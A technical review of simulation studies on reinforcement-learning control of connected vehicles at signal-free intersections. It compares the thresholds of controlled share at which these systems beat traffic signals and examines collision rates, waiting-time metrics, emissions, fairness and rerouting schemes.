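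$$R = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times C}{365 \times N \times V}$$

$C$ is the number of crashes, $N$ the number of years and $V$ the number of vehicles entering per day. In the guide's example, an intersection with 14,000 vehicles a day and 25 crashes in five years has a rate of 0.98.

VTrans, Vermont's transport agency, lists average crash rates for intersections by road type, from 0.12 crashes per million vehicles on expressways to 0.76 where certain rural roads meet.

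The lowest rate in Fan's main table, 0.59%, is about 5,900 vehicles in every million, or about 2,950 collisions if each involves two vehicles. A vehicle may pass several intersections on its trip, which lowers the rate per intersection. Even if every vehicle passed all 14, there would be about 210 collisions per million vehicles entering an intersection, nearly 280 times the highest of the Vermont averages.

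The baseline's collision rate is further from real-world rates. At 20% penetration, its rate of 6.89% equals about 2,460 collisions per million entering vehicles on the same generous assumption, more than 3,000 times the highest Vermont average. Unreported minor collisions can't plausibly account for a difference this large.

If the baseline does represent ordinary signals, it makes them thousands of times more dangerous than real ones. A method that has fewer collisions than these simulated signals could still be far more dangerous than a real traffic light. The ranking of the methods may also be unreliable, because SUMO's rules for counting collisions treat those inside and outside the intersection differently, so the simulator is unlikely to exaggerate every kind of collision equally.

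Other studies have the same problem as Fan's. *SIGN-MAPPO* reports a collision rate of 0.10%, one of the lowest for a learned policy. If it counts vehicles as Fan does, that is 1,000 vehicles in collisions per million. In Fang and colleagues' study, 1% of trials had a collision, with about eight vehicles in each trial. That figure isn't directly comparable, but it is also very high compared with real roads.

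More realistic simulations would produce few crashes. At 0.5 crashes per million entering vehicles, 100 runs with 7,897 vehicles each would produce at most about six, even if every vehicle passed all 14 intersections. A difference between six crashes in one setting and four in another could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need far more runs to compare safety by counting collisions, which is one reason to count near misses as well.

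A good signal-free controller could still be safer than signals. Dakota County, a road authority in Minnesota, notes that crashes often increase after it installs signals, especially rear-end crashes, although signals can reduce right-angle crashes. A bump in a queue and a side impact at full speed count equally in a single collision rate. Researchers could make a more useful comparison by first adjusting the simulated signals until they had about as many near misses of each type as real ones, then applying the same thresholds to every vehicle at the signal-free intersections.

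## Waiting times and congestion as the controlled share rises

In Wang and colleagues' simulations, controlling 5% of vehicles prevented gridlock at a large intersection, but about 70% had to be controlled before waiting times were shorter than with traffic signals at all four intersections. The 5% figure comes from a comparison with an intersection that has neither signals nor controlled vehicles, so it doesn't mean that controlling 5% of vehicles is enough to replace a signal.

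### Preventing gridlock

Wang and colleagues studied gridlock at the largest of their four Colorado Springs intersections, which has 21 incoming lanes. With no signals and only human drivers, congestion began at 200 vehicles an hour as they raised the traffic from 150 to 300. With 5% of vehicles controlled, the intersection handled its actual traffic, about 700 vehicles an hour, without congestion.

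They call an intersection congested when the average speed of the vehicles inside it is below 1 metre per second. This measure detects gridlock, where vehicles on crossing paths block each other, but not queues outside the intersection. A controlled vehicle that stops at the entrance keeps the intersection clear while the queue behind it grows, so an intersection could count as uncongested even if drivers waited many minutes.

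Preventing gridlock probably takes few controlled vehicles, because traffic only has to pause occasionally to let the intersection clear. A controlled vehicle waits to enter while another vehicle is on a crossing path, and it blocks the vehicles behind it, which gives those already in the intersection time to leave. To achieve shorter waits than a traffic signal, the controller also has to choose which lanes move and for how long. It has little influence over either when only 5% of vehicles are controlled, because an average of 19 human drivers follow each controlled vehicle it releases.

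### Beating the city's signals

The baseline for waiting times was the signal programme that Colorado Springs uses at these intersections, with only human drivers. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned each new vehicle to be controlled or human-driven, and averaged ten runs of 1,000 seconds at each penetration rate. The results below come from an earlier version of their paper. A minus sign means that vehicles waited less than they did with the signals.

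| Intersection | Incoming lanes | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | 21 | +31% | −5% | −31% | −50% | −43% | −82% |
| 449 | 19 | −68% | −77% | −77% | −76% | −77% | −79% |
| 332 | 18 | +13% | +25% | −20% | −31% | −25% | −63% |
| 334 | 16 | +34% | −19% | −4% | −61% | −46% | −70% |

The journal version has a similar threshold but smaller gains at full control. When 50% of vehicles were controlled, waiting times at three of the four intersections were 15% to 41% longer than with signals. At 70%, waiting times were shorter than with signals at all four, and at 100% the reductions ranged from 22% to 67%. The paper's introduction gives the largest reduction as 42%, which doesn't match these results.

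In the earlier version's table, vehicles at intersection 332 waited 25% longer than with signals when 60% of vehicles followed the controller. This contradicts that version's claim that the system beats signals in all cases at 60% and above.

Intersection 449 is unusual because the system already outperformed the signal by a wide margin at 50% and improved little after that. This is most likely because the signal there was poorly suited to the simulated traffic. The simulated turning counts differed from the real ones by 16% to 22%, depending on the intersection, so a signal programme timed for the real traffic was running on somewhat different traffic.

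One such intersection can distort an average. *Analyzing Emissions and Energy Efficiency at Unsignalized Real-world Intersections* (Villarreal, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that when 50% of vehicles were controlled, waiting times averaged over the four intersections were 15% shorter than with signals. But in both versions of Wang and colleagues' results, three of the four intersections did worse at that share than with signals.

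The policy also worked at intersections where it hadn't been trained. At a four-way intersection with 24 lanes, it matched or beat the traffic signals when at least 60% of vehicles followed the controller. At a three-way intersection with ten lanes, the threshold was 40% in one version of the paper and 50% in another. It may be lower there because a smaller intersection has fewer lanes to hold.

In all these results, waiting time includes only the time a vehicle stands still in the last 30 metres before the intersection, where about six cars fit in a lane. A 40-second stop farther back adds nothing to the average. This favours whichever method has longer queues, and the waiting times alone don't show which method that is.

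### What 200 vehicles an hour means

The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives the 200 and 700 figures in vehicles per hour, as if they described the whole intersection. If so, the simulated human drivers were very bad at crossing. Two hundred vehicles an hour is one every 18 seconds, while a single-lane all-way stop probably handles well over 1,000 an hour when there are few pedestrians.

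But one version of the paper lists the traffic at intersection 229 as 694 vehicles an hour *per lane*, which fits the figure of about 700. Nineteen of the intersection's lanes had traffic.

| | If the figures are for the whole intersection | If the figures are per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic at which congestion began | 200 an hour | 3,800 an hour in total |
| Actual traffic | 700 an hour | 13,300 an hour in total |
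| Controlled vehicles at 5% | one every 103 seconds in all lanes together | one every 103 seconds in each lane |

The 5% result is easier to explain with the per-lane figures. If 700 were the total, only about ten controlled vehicles would arrive during a 1,000-second run, and roughly half of the lanes would get none. So few vehicles would be unlikely to prevent gridlock at an intersection that jams without them.

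A different problem with the per-lane figures is that no ordinary four-phase signal could serve 700 vehicles an hour in every lane. If queued vehicles enter two seconds apart, a lane can pass 1,800 vehicles an hour on a permanent green light, and 450 if its light is green for a quarter of the time. A total of 13,300 is also far more than later studies report for whole networks in the same city. For example, Islam and Li's simulation of 18 intersections completed at most 745 trips in 500 seconds, or about 5,400 an hour.

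Published figures for the traffic volume differ. Another version of Wang and colleagues' paper lists 789 to 1,157 vehicles an hour per lane at the four intersections, instead of 515 to 694. Villarreal and colleagues repeat the higher figures, also per lane. Xiao and colleagues give a range of 900 to 1,200 vehicles an hour without mentioning lanes.

A few controlled vehicles greatly improved the traffic in this simulator, but on either reading of the figures, the result doesn't show that they would keep traffic moving where real drivers could not. If the figures are totals, real drivers cope with far more traffic than the simulated ones did. If they are per lane, the intersection was carrying 3,800 vehicles an hour when it jammed. That is about twice the highest capacity Wu gives for a single-lane all-way stop, and a city would be unlikely to run such an intersection without signals.

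### Signal failures and sudden falls in penetration

Wang and colleagues simulated a blackout at intersection 229 by switching off the signals after five minutes. With only human drivers, gridlock formed within 15 minutes of the failure, but with 50% of vehicles controlled, there was no congestion. They repeated the test at the other three intersections and got the same result.

At 50% penetration, the system was slower than working signals at three of these intersections but much better than no control. A city could therefore benefit from controlled vehicles as a backup long before it could remove its signals. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it depends on how badly human drivers manage alone. Most US states require drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and drivers who took turns this way might avoid or delay the gridlock.

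The share of controlled vehicles could also fall suddenly if radio links or software failed, or if people took over the driving. To test the effect, Wang and colleagues switched some controlled vehicles to the human driving model 100 seconds into a run. In an early version of the paper, average waiting times rose but then stayed stable at all four intersections, even when the controlled share fell from 100% to 40%.

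The journal version gives less reason for confidence. It describes traffic as stable after the share of controlled vehicles falls from 90% to 50%, but three of the four intersections were stable only at 90%. Even if traffic stays stable, drivers may wait longer than they would at a signal. A city that had removed its signals when the share was 90% could not quickly restore the shorter waits.

### How better signals would raise the threshold

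The controlled share needed to outperform a traffic signal depends on which signal is used for comparison. In Parks-Young and Sharon's simulations of three Utah intersections with no controlled vehicles, signals that adjusted to traffic produced roughly 30% to 65% less delay than fixed-time signals. Delay and waiting time are different measures, but these figures suggest how much a better signal could matter.

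Suppose a better signal had 30% or 60% shorter waits than the Colorado Springs programme. The controlled vehicles would then need reductions of more than 30% or 60% in the table above just to win. The penetration rates at which they first do so are:

| Intersection | City's programme | Signal with 30% shorter waits | Signal with 60% shorter waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 449 | 50% or less | 50% or less | 50% or less |
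| 332 | 70% | 80%, but not at 90% | 100% |
| 334 | 60% | 80% | 80%, but not at 90% |

Given the journal version's smaller gains, the controller would never beat a signal with waits 30% shorter than the city's current programme at the intersection that improved by 22% under full control. The city's programme may already be well timed, in which case a better signal would shorten waits by less. But the threshold of 60% to 70% can't be applied to every signal.

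Xiao and colleagues report shorter waits than at signals when more than 40% of vehicles were controlled. Their 444 scenarios use road maps from 20 countries with randomly generated trips. Where a map didn't specify the type of signal, the conversion software assigned one with fixed times that were not tuned to the traffic. A well-run signal would be harder to outperform, so we can't infer much from the 40% threshold about replacing one.

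Their reward also uses the signal's average waiting time as the target. A policy loses points if its average wait falls outside a range around that value, whether the wait is longer or shorter. A policy that eliminated waiting would get the same score on this part of the reward as one that doubled the signal's wait. Another part of the reward encourages throughput, which could still push waiting times down.

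Signal-free control can also beat an adaptive signal. *LIDSA* (2026) compares its controller for autonomous intersections with a fixed-time signal, an adaptive signal called SCATS, a reservation system and a rule-based controller that gives speed advice. Its controller had the lowest average delay at low (10.5 seconds), medium (22.2 seconds) and high demand (261.7 seconds). At high demand, however, the average delay was still over four minutes, and the speed-advice controller served slightly more vehicles. The comparison varies demand but not the share of controlled vehicles, so it doesn't show what share is needed.

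Another weakness of most comparisons is that they change both the control method and the vehicles. They compare controlled vehicles at an intersection without signals with only human drivers at one with signals. The vehicles alone can make a large difference. In *MIXSim* (2026), a traffic model, raising the automated share from 0% to 100% on a grid of roads with unchanged signals cut total time in the network by 80%, from 2,115 to 421 vehicle-hours.

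Automated vehicles in *MIXSim* keep shorter time gaps, so more of them can pass through a green light. But Sekar and Nezamoddini, who used reinforcement learning to set a signal's green times, found that throughput barely changed, staying between 55.6 and 56.25 vehicles a minute at every penetration rate. Delay improved most when a modest share of vehicles was automated, and less at higher shares.

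This problem is probably smaller in Wang and colleagues' results, because their controlled vehicles use the same car-following model as human drivers until they reach the control zone. A fair test would still run the same mix of vehicles through the intersection with and without signals.

### Who loses when only the average counts

A controller can shorten the average wait by making vehicles on a quiet approach wait longer. Suppose 900 vehicles an hour arrive on a busy road and wait 5 seconds each, while 100 arrive on a side road and wait 60 seconds each. The average wait is 10.5 seconds. If the controller gives the busy road more time, so that the wait falls to 3 seconds there and rises to 75 on the side road, the average falls to 10.2 seconds.

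Islam and Li measured this effect on their 18-intersection network. They define maximum starvation as the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any approach stays above 60 seconds. They also report the 99th-percentile wait, which only one vehicle in a hundred exceeds. The table compares their method, without its optional rerouting system, with their rerun of Wang and colleagues' method. All values are in seconds.

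| Penetration rate | Starvation, Wang and colleagues | Starvation, Islam and Li | 99th-percentile wait, Wang and colleagues | 99th-percentile wait, Islam and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 437 | 243 | 151 | 107 |
| 50% | 344 | 255 | 128 | 103 |
| 60% | 270 | 229 | 143 | 95 |
| 70% | 272 | 196 | 88 | 71 |
| 80% | 330 | 192 | 102 | 84 |
| 90% | 375 | 140 | 128 | 61 |

With signals and only human drivers, the average wait was 7.1 seconds, the 99th-percentile wait was 135 seconds, and starvation was 500 seconds. When 40% of vehicles followed the controller, Wang and colleagues' method had a shorter average wait than the signals, at 6.4 seconds, but a longer 99th-percentile wait.

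Islam and Li point out that approaches with little traffic starve when a policy optimizes only for efficiency. A low penetration rate makes this worse. If 100 vehicles an hour arrive on a side road and 40% are controlled, a controlled vehicle arrives every 90 seconds on average. Until it does, no vehicle reports the queue to the others, and the human drivers at the front have to find their own gap.

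Islam and Li's reward penalises unequal queues, and their method had shorter starvation times than the older one at every share of controlled vehicles. The average wait was also shorter than with signals. It was 5.69 seconds when 40% of vehicles were controlled, a 20% reduction, and 3.71 seconds at 90%, a 48% reduction. The 53% reduction in their abstract includes the effect of rerouting.

The 500 seconds of starvation at the signals is suspicious because measurement lasted exactly 500 seconds. On at least one approach, the average wait never fell below a minute, which Islam and Li describe as complete gridlock. A city engineer would probably give that approach more green time, and that might remove much of the learned methods' advantage.

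The average wait also excludes most of the lost time. With traffic signals, drivers waited an average of 7.1 seconds but were delayed by an average of 47 seconds. This is partly because delay is measured over a whole trip, which may include several intersections, but waiting time also excludes slow driving and any queue beyond the control zone. With the learned methods, average delay fell to between 16 and 26 seconds, a much larger reduction than in waiting time.

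Throughput improved less. Vehicles completed 690 to 745 trips in 500 seconds under the learned methods, with and without rerouting, compared with 622 under the signals. Islam and Li also report that 1,270 to 1,483 vehicles crossed each intersection in that time with their method. These figures make sense as totals for the whole network, at about two crossings per completed trip. They can't be averages per intersection, because that would mean more than 30 crossings per completed trip in a network with only 18 intersections. Crossings were highest at 40% penetration, the lowest rate tested, so they didn't rise steadily as more vehicles were controlled.

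### Fuel and emissions

Stopping and accelerating burn fuel, so shorter queues should reduce emissions. Villarreal and colleagues tested this at Wang and colleagues' four intersections, using SUMO's emission model for petrol cars. They trained a separate policy for each penetration rate from 10% to 100% and compared each with human drivers at signals. The table shows the change in average emissions per second.

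| Penetration rate | Fuel, four intersections | Fuel, whole network | Carbon monoxide, whole network | Hydrocarbons, whole network | Nitrogen oxides, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3% | −3% | +23% | +20% | 0% |
| 30% | −16% | −8% | +9% | +7% | −6% |
| 50% | −21% | −7% | +5% | +4% | −6% |
| 70% | −27% | −9% | 0% | −1% | −8% |
| 100% | −26% | −14% | −19% | −18% | −15% |

In the model, each litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so carbon dioxide emissions follow fuel use almost exactly. Average fuel use near the four intersections was lower than with signals at every penetration rate, but a rate of 30% was needed to lower it at all four. Reducing carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons near the intersections also took 30%, and reducing them across the whole network generally took 60% or more.

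Fuel use fell at some penetration rates even though drivers waited longer than at signals. Villarreal and colleagues attribute this to smoother driving because average acceleration stayed close to zero at 20%, 40% and 60% penetration, but cars standing in a queue also have zero acceleration.

Villarreal and colleagues report fuel per second so that the result doesn't depend on how many cars pass through, but this measure makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. Suppose one car crosses in 30 seconds and burns 0.75 millilitres a second, or 22.5 millilitres in total. Another takes 45 seconds and burns 0.60 millilitres a second, or 27 millilitres in total. The second car uses 20% less fuel per second but 20% more fuel to cross.

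The reductions at low penetration may therefore reflect longer waits with the engine idling. A real saving is much more likely at high penetration, where waiting times also fell. Measuring fuel per completed trip would show whether the savings are real.

Islam and Li found a smaller reduction in fuel use, about 5%, that hardly changed between 40% and 90% penetration. They report fuel use of roughly 750 to 760 millilitres a second, about 1,000 times Villarreal and colleagues' values. At that rate a car would empty a 50-litre tank in just over a minute, so the unit must be wrong, though the percentage could still be right.

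### Why the thresholds differ and the curves zigzag

The table brings together the main comparisons, including earlier results for reservations and for Yan and Wu's blocking method.

| Study | Layout | Baseline | Penetration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, gridlock | One intersection, 21 incoming lanes | No signals, only human drivers | 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, waiting time | Four intersections, 16 to 21 incoming lanes | City's signal programme | 60–70% at three, 50% or less at one |
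| Xiao and colleagues, waiting time | Intersections and roundabouts from 20 countries | Fixed-time signals | Above 40% |
| Islam and Li, waiting time | 18 intersections | Fixed signals | 40% or less |
| Villarreal and colleagues, fuel per second | Wang and colleagues' four intersections | Signals, only human drivers | 10% on average, 30% at all four |
| Yan and Wu, throughput | Single-lane roads, no turns | Signal tuned for each traffic level | Close to the signal at 33–50%, best at 33% |
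| Dresner and Stone, delay | Three lanes on each approach, reservations with signals | Ordinary signals | About 90% for a large gain |
| Parks-Young and Sharon, delay | Three Utah intersections, original H-AIM | Actuated and adaptive signals | About 50–70% |

The lowest thresholds come from studies with the weakest baselines. Islam and Li's signals gave one approach too little green time throughout the measurement, and Xiao and colleagues' signals were not tuned to the traffic. Yan and Wu's policies came close to a carefully tuned signal at their best penetration rates but didn't clearly outperform it. The studies also differ in methods, layouts and measures, so the baseline can't explain every difference in their results, but it probably matters at least as much as the control method.

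Waiting times don't always fall as penetration rises, even within one study. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* reports shorter waits with signals removed from eight of its 14 intersections than with signals at all 14, at each of five penetration rates from 40% to 80%. But waits were longer at 50% and 70% than at the rates on either side. The best result was at 80%, where the average wait was 5.09 seconds instead of 6.17, a reduction of 17.5% (the paper rounds this to 20%).

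Each result is based on 100 simulation runs, so random differences in traffic are unlikely to explain the zigzag. More likely, training happened to produce worse policies at some penetration rates. Training several policies at each rate would show how much of the zigzag comes from chance in training. Without that, a difference in results between rates 10 percentage points apart is weak evidence that the rate itself made the difference.

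The average wait across the network also depends on how many intersections lose their signals and which ones, because releasing traffic quickly at one intersection can lengthen the queue at the next. With 50% of vehicles controlled, the average wait was 5.86 seconds with two signal-free intersections, 7.92 with six and 6.11 with eight. At that share, nine of the 14 intersections had shorter waits than with signals, and at 80%, 11 did. One intersection improved by 98%, while another improved only when ten of the 14 had no signals.

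Three of Wang and colleagues' four intersections did worse with 90% of vehicles controlled than with 80%. A weaker policy at 90% could explain this, but so could traffic passing from one intersection to the next, since all four lie along the same main road. When Islam and Li reran the method, starvation and the 99th-percentile wait also worsened between 70% and 90%. That makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, although Wang and colleagues' waiting times were shortest at 100%.

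## Keeping enough controlled vehicles at every intersection of a network

Each intersection depends on the share of controlled vehicles among those that arrive there, which can differ from the citywide average. For example, if 40% of a city's vehicles are controlled, the share could be 60% at one intersection and 20% at another with equal traffic.

If controlled and human-driven vehicles arrive in random order, the chance that ten vehicles in a row are all human-driven is $(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the share of controlled vehicles at that intersection. This chance is 0.01% at the first intersection and 11% at the second. Using the citywide rate of 40% at both intersections would give 0.6%.

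On an approach with 120 vehicles an hour, ten arrivals take about five minutes. A run of ten or more human drivers would occur there two or three times an hour if 20% of vehicles were controlled, but only about once in 130 hours if 60% were. During such a run, the controller can't hold traffic in the lane.

The share of controlled vehicles can differ from place to place for lasting reasons. In *Large-scale Mixed Traffic Control Using Dynamic Vehicle Routing and Privacy-Preserving Crowdsourcing*, Wang, Li and Pan (2023) assume that people driving home from work flood certain roads with human-driven vehicles. The share also varies by chance. If 40% of all vehicles are controlled, a road with ten vehicles has three or fewer controlled ones 38% of the time.

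### Making a road cheaper when it lacks controlled vehicles

Islam and Li combine their Stop-or-Go policy with a system that reroutes controlled vehicles:

1. A central coordinator measures the controlled share of the vehicles on every road.
2. It fits a straight line through the last five measurements and extends the line to predict the share a little later.
3. It compares the prediction with a target, set 5 percentage points below the overall penetration rate. If the prediction is lower, the difference is the road's shortage.
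4. It lowers the cost of each road in proportion to its shortage and broadcasts the new costs to all controlled vehicles.
5. A controlled vehicle may look for a new route if it hasn't changed route recently and is at least 50 metres from the next junction. Even then, it does so only 15% of the time, so that vehicles don't all switch at once.
6. The vehicle finds the cheapest route at the new costs. It takes that route only if the real length is no more than 20% above that of its original shortest route.

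The cost formula is

$$\tau' = \tau - \alpha\,\hat{S}\,\tau, \qquad \hat{S} = \max\left(0,\ P_{\text{target}} - \hat{P}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the road, $\hat{P}$ the predicted share and $\hat{S}$ the shortage. Islam and Li set $\alpha$, the strength of the incentive, to 1.

For example, a city has 40% penetration and a target of 35%, and the last five measurements on a 400-metre road are 30%, 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. The line predicts 18% two updates ahead, a shortage of 17 percentage points, so the road counts as 332 metres instead of 400. A vehicle whose shortest route is 2,000 metres would switch to a 2,050-metre route that uses this road, because that route counts as only 1,982 metres. It wouldn't switch to a 2,100-metre route that uses the road, because that one counts as 2,032 metres.

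The incentive is weaker when few vehicles are controlled. A road with no controlled vehicles gets a discount of 35% at 40% penetration and 85% at 90%. The formula also does not account for how busy a road is. At 40% penetration, a side street with a single human-driven car gets the full 35% discount, while a main road with six controlled vehicles out of 20 gets only 5%.

### Better at 90%, mostly worse at 40%

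Islam and Li ran the same 18-intersection network with and without routing. The table gives the results with routing and, in brackets, the change from the results without it. Overrides are the Go decisions that the fixed safety rule blocked.

| Penetration rate | Maximum starvation | 99th-percentile wait | Overrides, % of Go decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 281 s (+16%) | 126 s (+18%) | 20.0 (+27%) |
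| 50% | 211 s (−17%) | 96 s (−7%) | 23.6 (+14%) |
| 60% | 177 s (−22%) | 70 s (−26%) | 5.6 (−33%) |
| 70% | 109 s (−45%) | 55 s (−22%) | 4.6 (0%) |
| 80% | 152 s (−21%) | 64 s (−24%) | 5.8 (−20%) |
| 90% | 70 s (−50%) | 48 s (−21%) | 2.6 (−8%) |

At 90% penetration, routing also cut the average wait from 3.71 to 3.34 seconds. At 40%, the average wait rose slightly, from 5.69 to 5.85 seconds, although the number of vehicles crossing intersections rose by 9%. Islam and Li argue that the wait rose because sending scarce controlled vehicles to one intersection takes them away from another.

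The detours may account for much of the 9%. A vehicle on a longer route crosses more intersections, which raises the number of crossings even if vehicles complete no more trips. At 40% penetration, total crossings would rise by 8% if every controlled vehicle crossed 20% more intersections. Each extra crossing can also add some waiting. But detours alone don't easily explain the longer starvation or the additional overrides, so Islam and Li are probably at least partly right.

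They conclude that routing needs a minimum penetration rate somewhere between 50% and 60%. The overrides fit this threshold, since they increased at 50% and fell at 60%. Starvation and the longest waits had already improved at 50%, which would put the threshold lower. The exact threshold is uncertain because there were only ten runs at each rate.

It isn't obvious why there should be a threshold, because evening out the shares of controlled vehicles between intersections lowers the average chance of ten arrivals without a controlled vehicle at any penetration rate. If routing brought both intersections in the opening example to 40%, this average would fall from 5.4% to 0.6%.

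One possible reason is that the system was correcting random variation. Every new vehicle in the simulation was equally likely to be controlled wherever it started, so no neighbourhood had a lasting shortage. A chance shortage may disappear before a rerouted vehicle arrives, and that vehicle is then missing from its old route. Such shortages are more common at low penetration. A road with ten vehicles falls below the target by chance 38% of the time at 40% penetration, compared with 26% at 90%. Where local penetration rates differ for lasting reasons, routing might help at lower rates than Islam and Li's results suggest.

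### Choosing which vehicles to send

Wang, Li and Pan's earlier system corrected lasting shortages of controlled vehicles. In their simulations of Colorado Springs, only 20% of vehicles were controlled at several busy entry points. At the other entry points, the share was 5 percentage points above the target, because without a surplus at least one road would always be below the target.

Each controlled vehicle in this system counts the vehicles within 30 metres and reports only the controlled share, which protects the privacy of the drivers around it. A road without controlled vehicles sends no reports, so the coordinator has to rely on a forecast based on the roads leading into it. If a road with $N$ vehicles has a controlled share $P$ more than 5 percentage points below the target, the coordinator requests

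$$D = \left\lceil (P_{\text{target}} - P)\,N \right\rceil$$

controlled vehicles from a neighbouring road that is above the target. The brackets mean rounding up. Each candidate calculates a score, the distance to the road plus the extra length of its trip, and the coordinator picks the vehicles with the lowest scores. The coordinator never learns their destinations.

This formula accounts for how busy a road is, but the number of vehicles it gives is too low. Suppose six of the 20 vehicles on a road are controlled and the target is 50%. The coordinator requests four more, which gives ten out of 24, or 42%. It would have to request eight to reach 50%. A later request can make up the difference.

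With a 50% target, routing reduced the average shortage by up to 69.4%. It also cut the average wait by up to 27% compared with the same Stop-or-Go control without routing. Wang, Li and Pan report that, with routing, waits were shorter than with traffic signals at penetrations of 50% or more, compared with 60% or more without routing. They tested no target below 50%, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Islam and Li's poor results at 40%.

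### Who bears the detours

Only the people in controlled vehicles have to take detours, though everyone at the intersection may benefit. Islam and Li limit each detour to 20% but don't report how much farther the vehicles drove. Wang, Li and Pan prefer short detours but set no limit.

Even modest detours can add more time than they save. At 90% penetration, routing shortened the average wait by 0.37 seconds. A 20% detour on a 2-kilometre trip adds 400 metres, or about 29 seconds at 50 km/h. If more than about one vehicle in 78 made such a detour, the extra driving would outweigh the reduction in waiting. Routing may therefore not save time overall, and its main benefit is shorter starvation on neglected approaches.

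The limit may also be looser than it sounds. Islam and Li compare the new route from the vehicle's current road with its original shortest route. If the original route includes the distance already driven, a vehicle halfway through a 2-kilometre trip could accept another 2.4 kilometres, for a total of 3.4 kilometres. Only large discounts would make such a long route the cheapest.

Human drivers may respond by changing their own routes. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) analyses automated vehicles that choose routes to minimise everyone's total travel time, while human drivers minimise their own. After the human drivers adjust, total travel time can fall, rise or stay the same, depending on the network. It rises if the automated vehicles lose more time on their detours than the other drivers gain. In one example with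 five routes, total travel time increased as the automated share grew from zero to about 5%. Detours chosen to even out the controlled share, rather than to reduce total travel time, are even less certain to reduce it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make detours more acceptable:

- **Paying for them.** Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, consider a planner who offers users of automated vehicles incentives to take longer routes.
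- **Limiting inequality.** *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) caps the ratio between the travel times of people making the same trip.
- **Taking turns.** Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, give the example of three commuters who each need 5 minutes without coordination. With coordination, two need 3 minutes and one needs 6. If they rotate the long route over three days, each averages 4 minutes.

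In Hoffmann and colleagues' simulation of Barcelona, half of the rotations evened out within 11 days, but 5% took more than 90. Taking turns suits regular commuters, but it would be harder to apply to shortages of controlled vehicles, which can appear on a different road every few minutes.

### When most trips follow the same route

Where people travel also affects how many controlled vehicles reach each approach. *Origin-Destination Pattern Effects* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight trip patterns on a network with two signal-free intersections and 12 with signals. Each simulation had 8,000 vehicles and lasted 1,000 seconds.

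When trips were spread evenly over 12 combinations of origin and destination, the average wait was between 2.2 and 5.1 seconds, depending on the penetration rate. In the other patterns, where two combinations made up 70% or 90% of trips, it was between 6.7 and 18.1 seconds.

When most trips are concentrated on a few combinations, the others have few controlled vehicles. If two of the twelve combinations make up 90% of trips and the other ten share the rest equally, each of those ten has about 80 vehicles. At 25% penetration, a controlled vehicle sets out on each of them once every 50 seconds. If trips were spread evenly across all twelve, one would set out on each every 6 seconds.

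But this scarcity can't be the main reason for the longer waits, because the same pattern appeared with signals at all 14 intersections, where the average wait was 2.4 seconds for evenly spread trips and 8.0 to 12.7 seconds for the others. Concentrated trips overload some roads. The study suggests changing the main directions of travel to reduce congestion, but a city has little control over where people live and work.

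The all-signal network had shorter waits than the combined network, which had two fewer signals, in 28 of the 32 combinations of trip pattern and penetration rate. The study still concludes that this kind of control remains feasible when trip patterns change, but its results support that only in the sense that traffic kept moving.

### Where to keep the signals

If there are too few controlled vehicles for every intersection, spreading them evenly may be the wrong aim. In Wang and colleagues' original study, three of the four intersections needed 60% to 70% of vehicles to be controlled to beat the city's signals. In the opening example, evening out the shares would leave both intersections at 40%, where signals would probably do better. A city could instead remove the signal at the intersection with 60% and keep the one at the intersection with 20%. This choice depends on the share at each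 intersection at the worst time of day.

*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the choice of intersection matters. The table covers eight of the network's 14 intersections, in the version where eight have no signals. Their results change suddenly between versions, which suggests that these are the eight whose signals were removed.

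| Intersection | Vehicles in 500 s, with signals | Wait with signals | Wait at 50% penetration | Wait at 80% penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 515 | 9.7 s | 11.5 s | 8.8 s |
| 7 | 488 | 12.9 s | 20.0 s | 15.8 s |
| 3 | 464 | 7.3 s | 7.4 s | 5.6 s |
| 1 | 391 | 5.3 s | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |
| 8 | 198 | 7.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| 2 | 194 | 3.1 s | 6.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 88 | 5.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
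| 4 | 56 | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |

With 50% of vehicles controlled, waits were longer than with signals at the three busiest intersections and shorter at four of the other five. At 80%, only intersection 7 still had longer waits. But 11% to 15% fewer vehicles got through the three busiest intersections than with signals, so some of the shorter waits there may not reflect queues farther back.

These results favour removing signals at quieter intersections first and keeping them at the busiest ones for longer. Intersection 2 shows the risk of relying on a single trained policy. At 40% penetration, its average wait was under 0.4 seconds in every version that appears to have removed its signal, but at 50% it was between 7 and 17 seconds. A shortage of controlled vehicles can't explain the longer waits, because there were more of these vehicles at 50%.

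The researchers suspect that the results with six signal-free intersections were bad partly because the intersections were poorly chosen, and they plan to study how to choose better ones. Safety could also affect the choice, but Fan's simulated collision rates for combined networks are too far from real rates to guide it.

A city can also keep all its signals and still benefit from routing. In *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic*, Tzortzoglou, Zhu and Malikopoulos (2026) simulated a network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 16 combinations of origin and destination. With only human drivers, replacing fixed signal times with optimised ones cut the average trip from 13.8 to 12.4 minutes. Automating half of the vehicles and controlling their speeds near intersections brought no further improvement. Routing those vehicles to reduce congestion then cut the average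 to 11.7 minutes.

Routing shortened the average trip in 12 of the 16 combinations, by more than three minutes in one case, and lengthened it in the other four by up to 26 seconds. Better signals saved about twice as much time as routing and required no automated vehicles.

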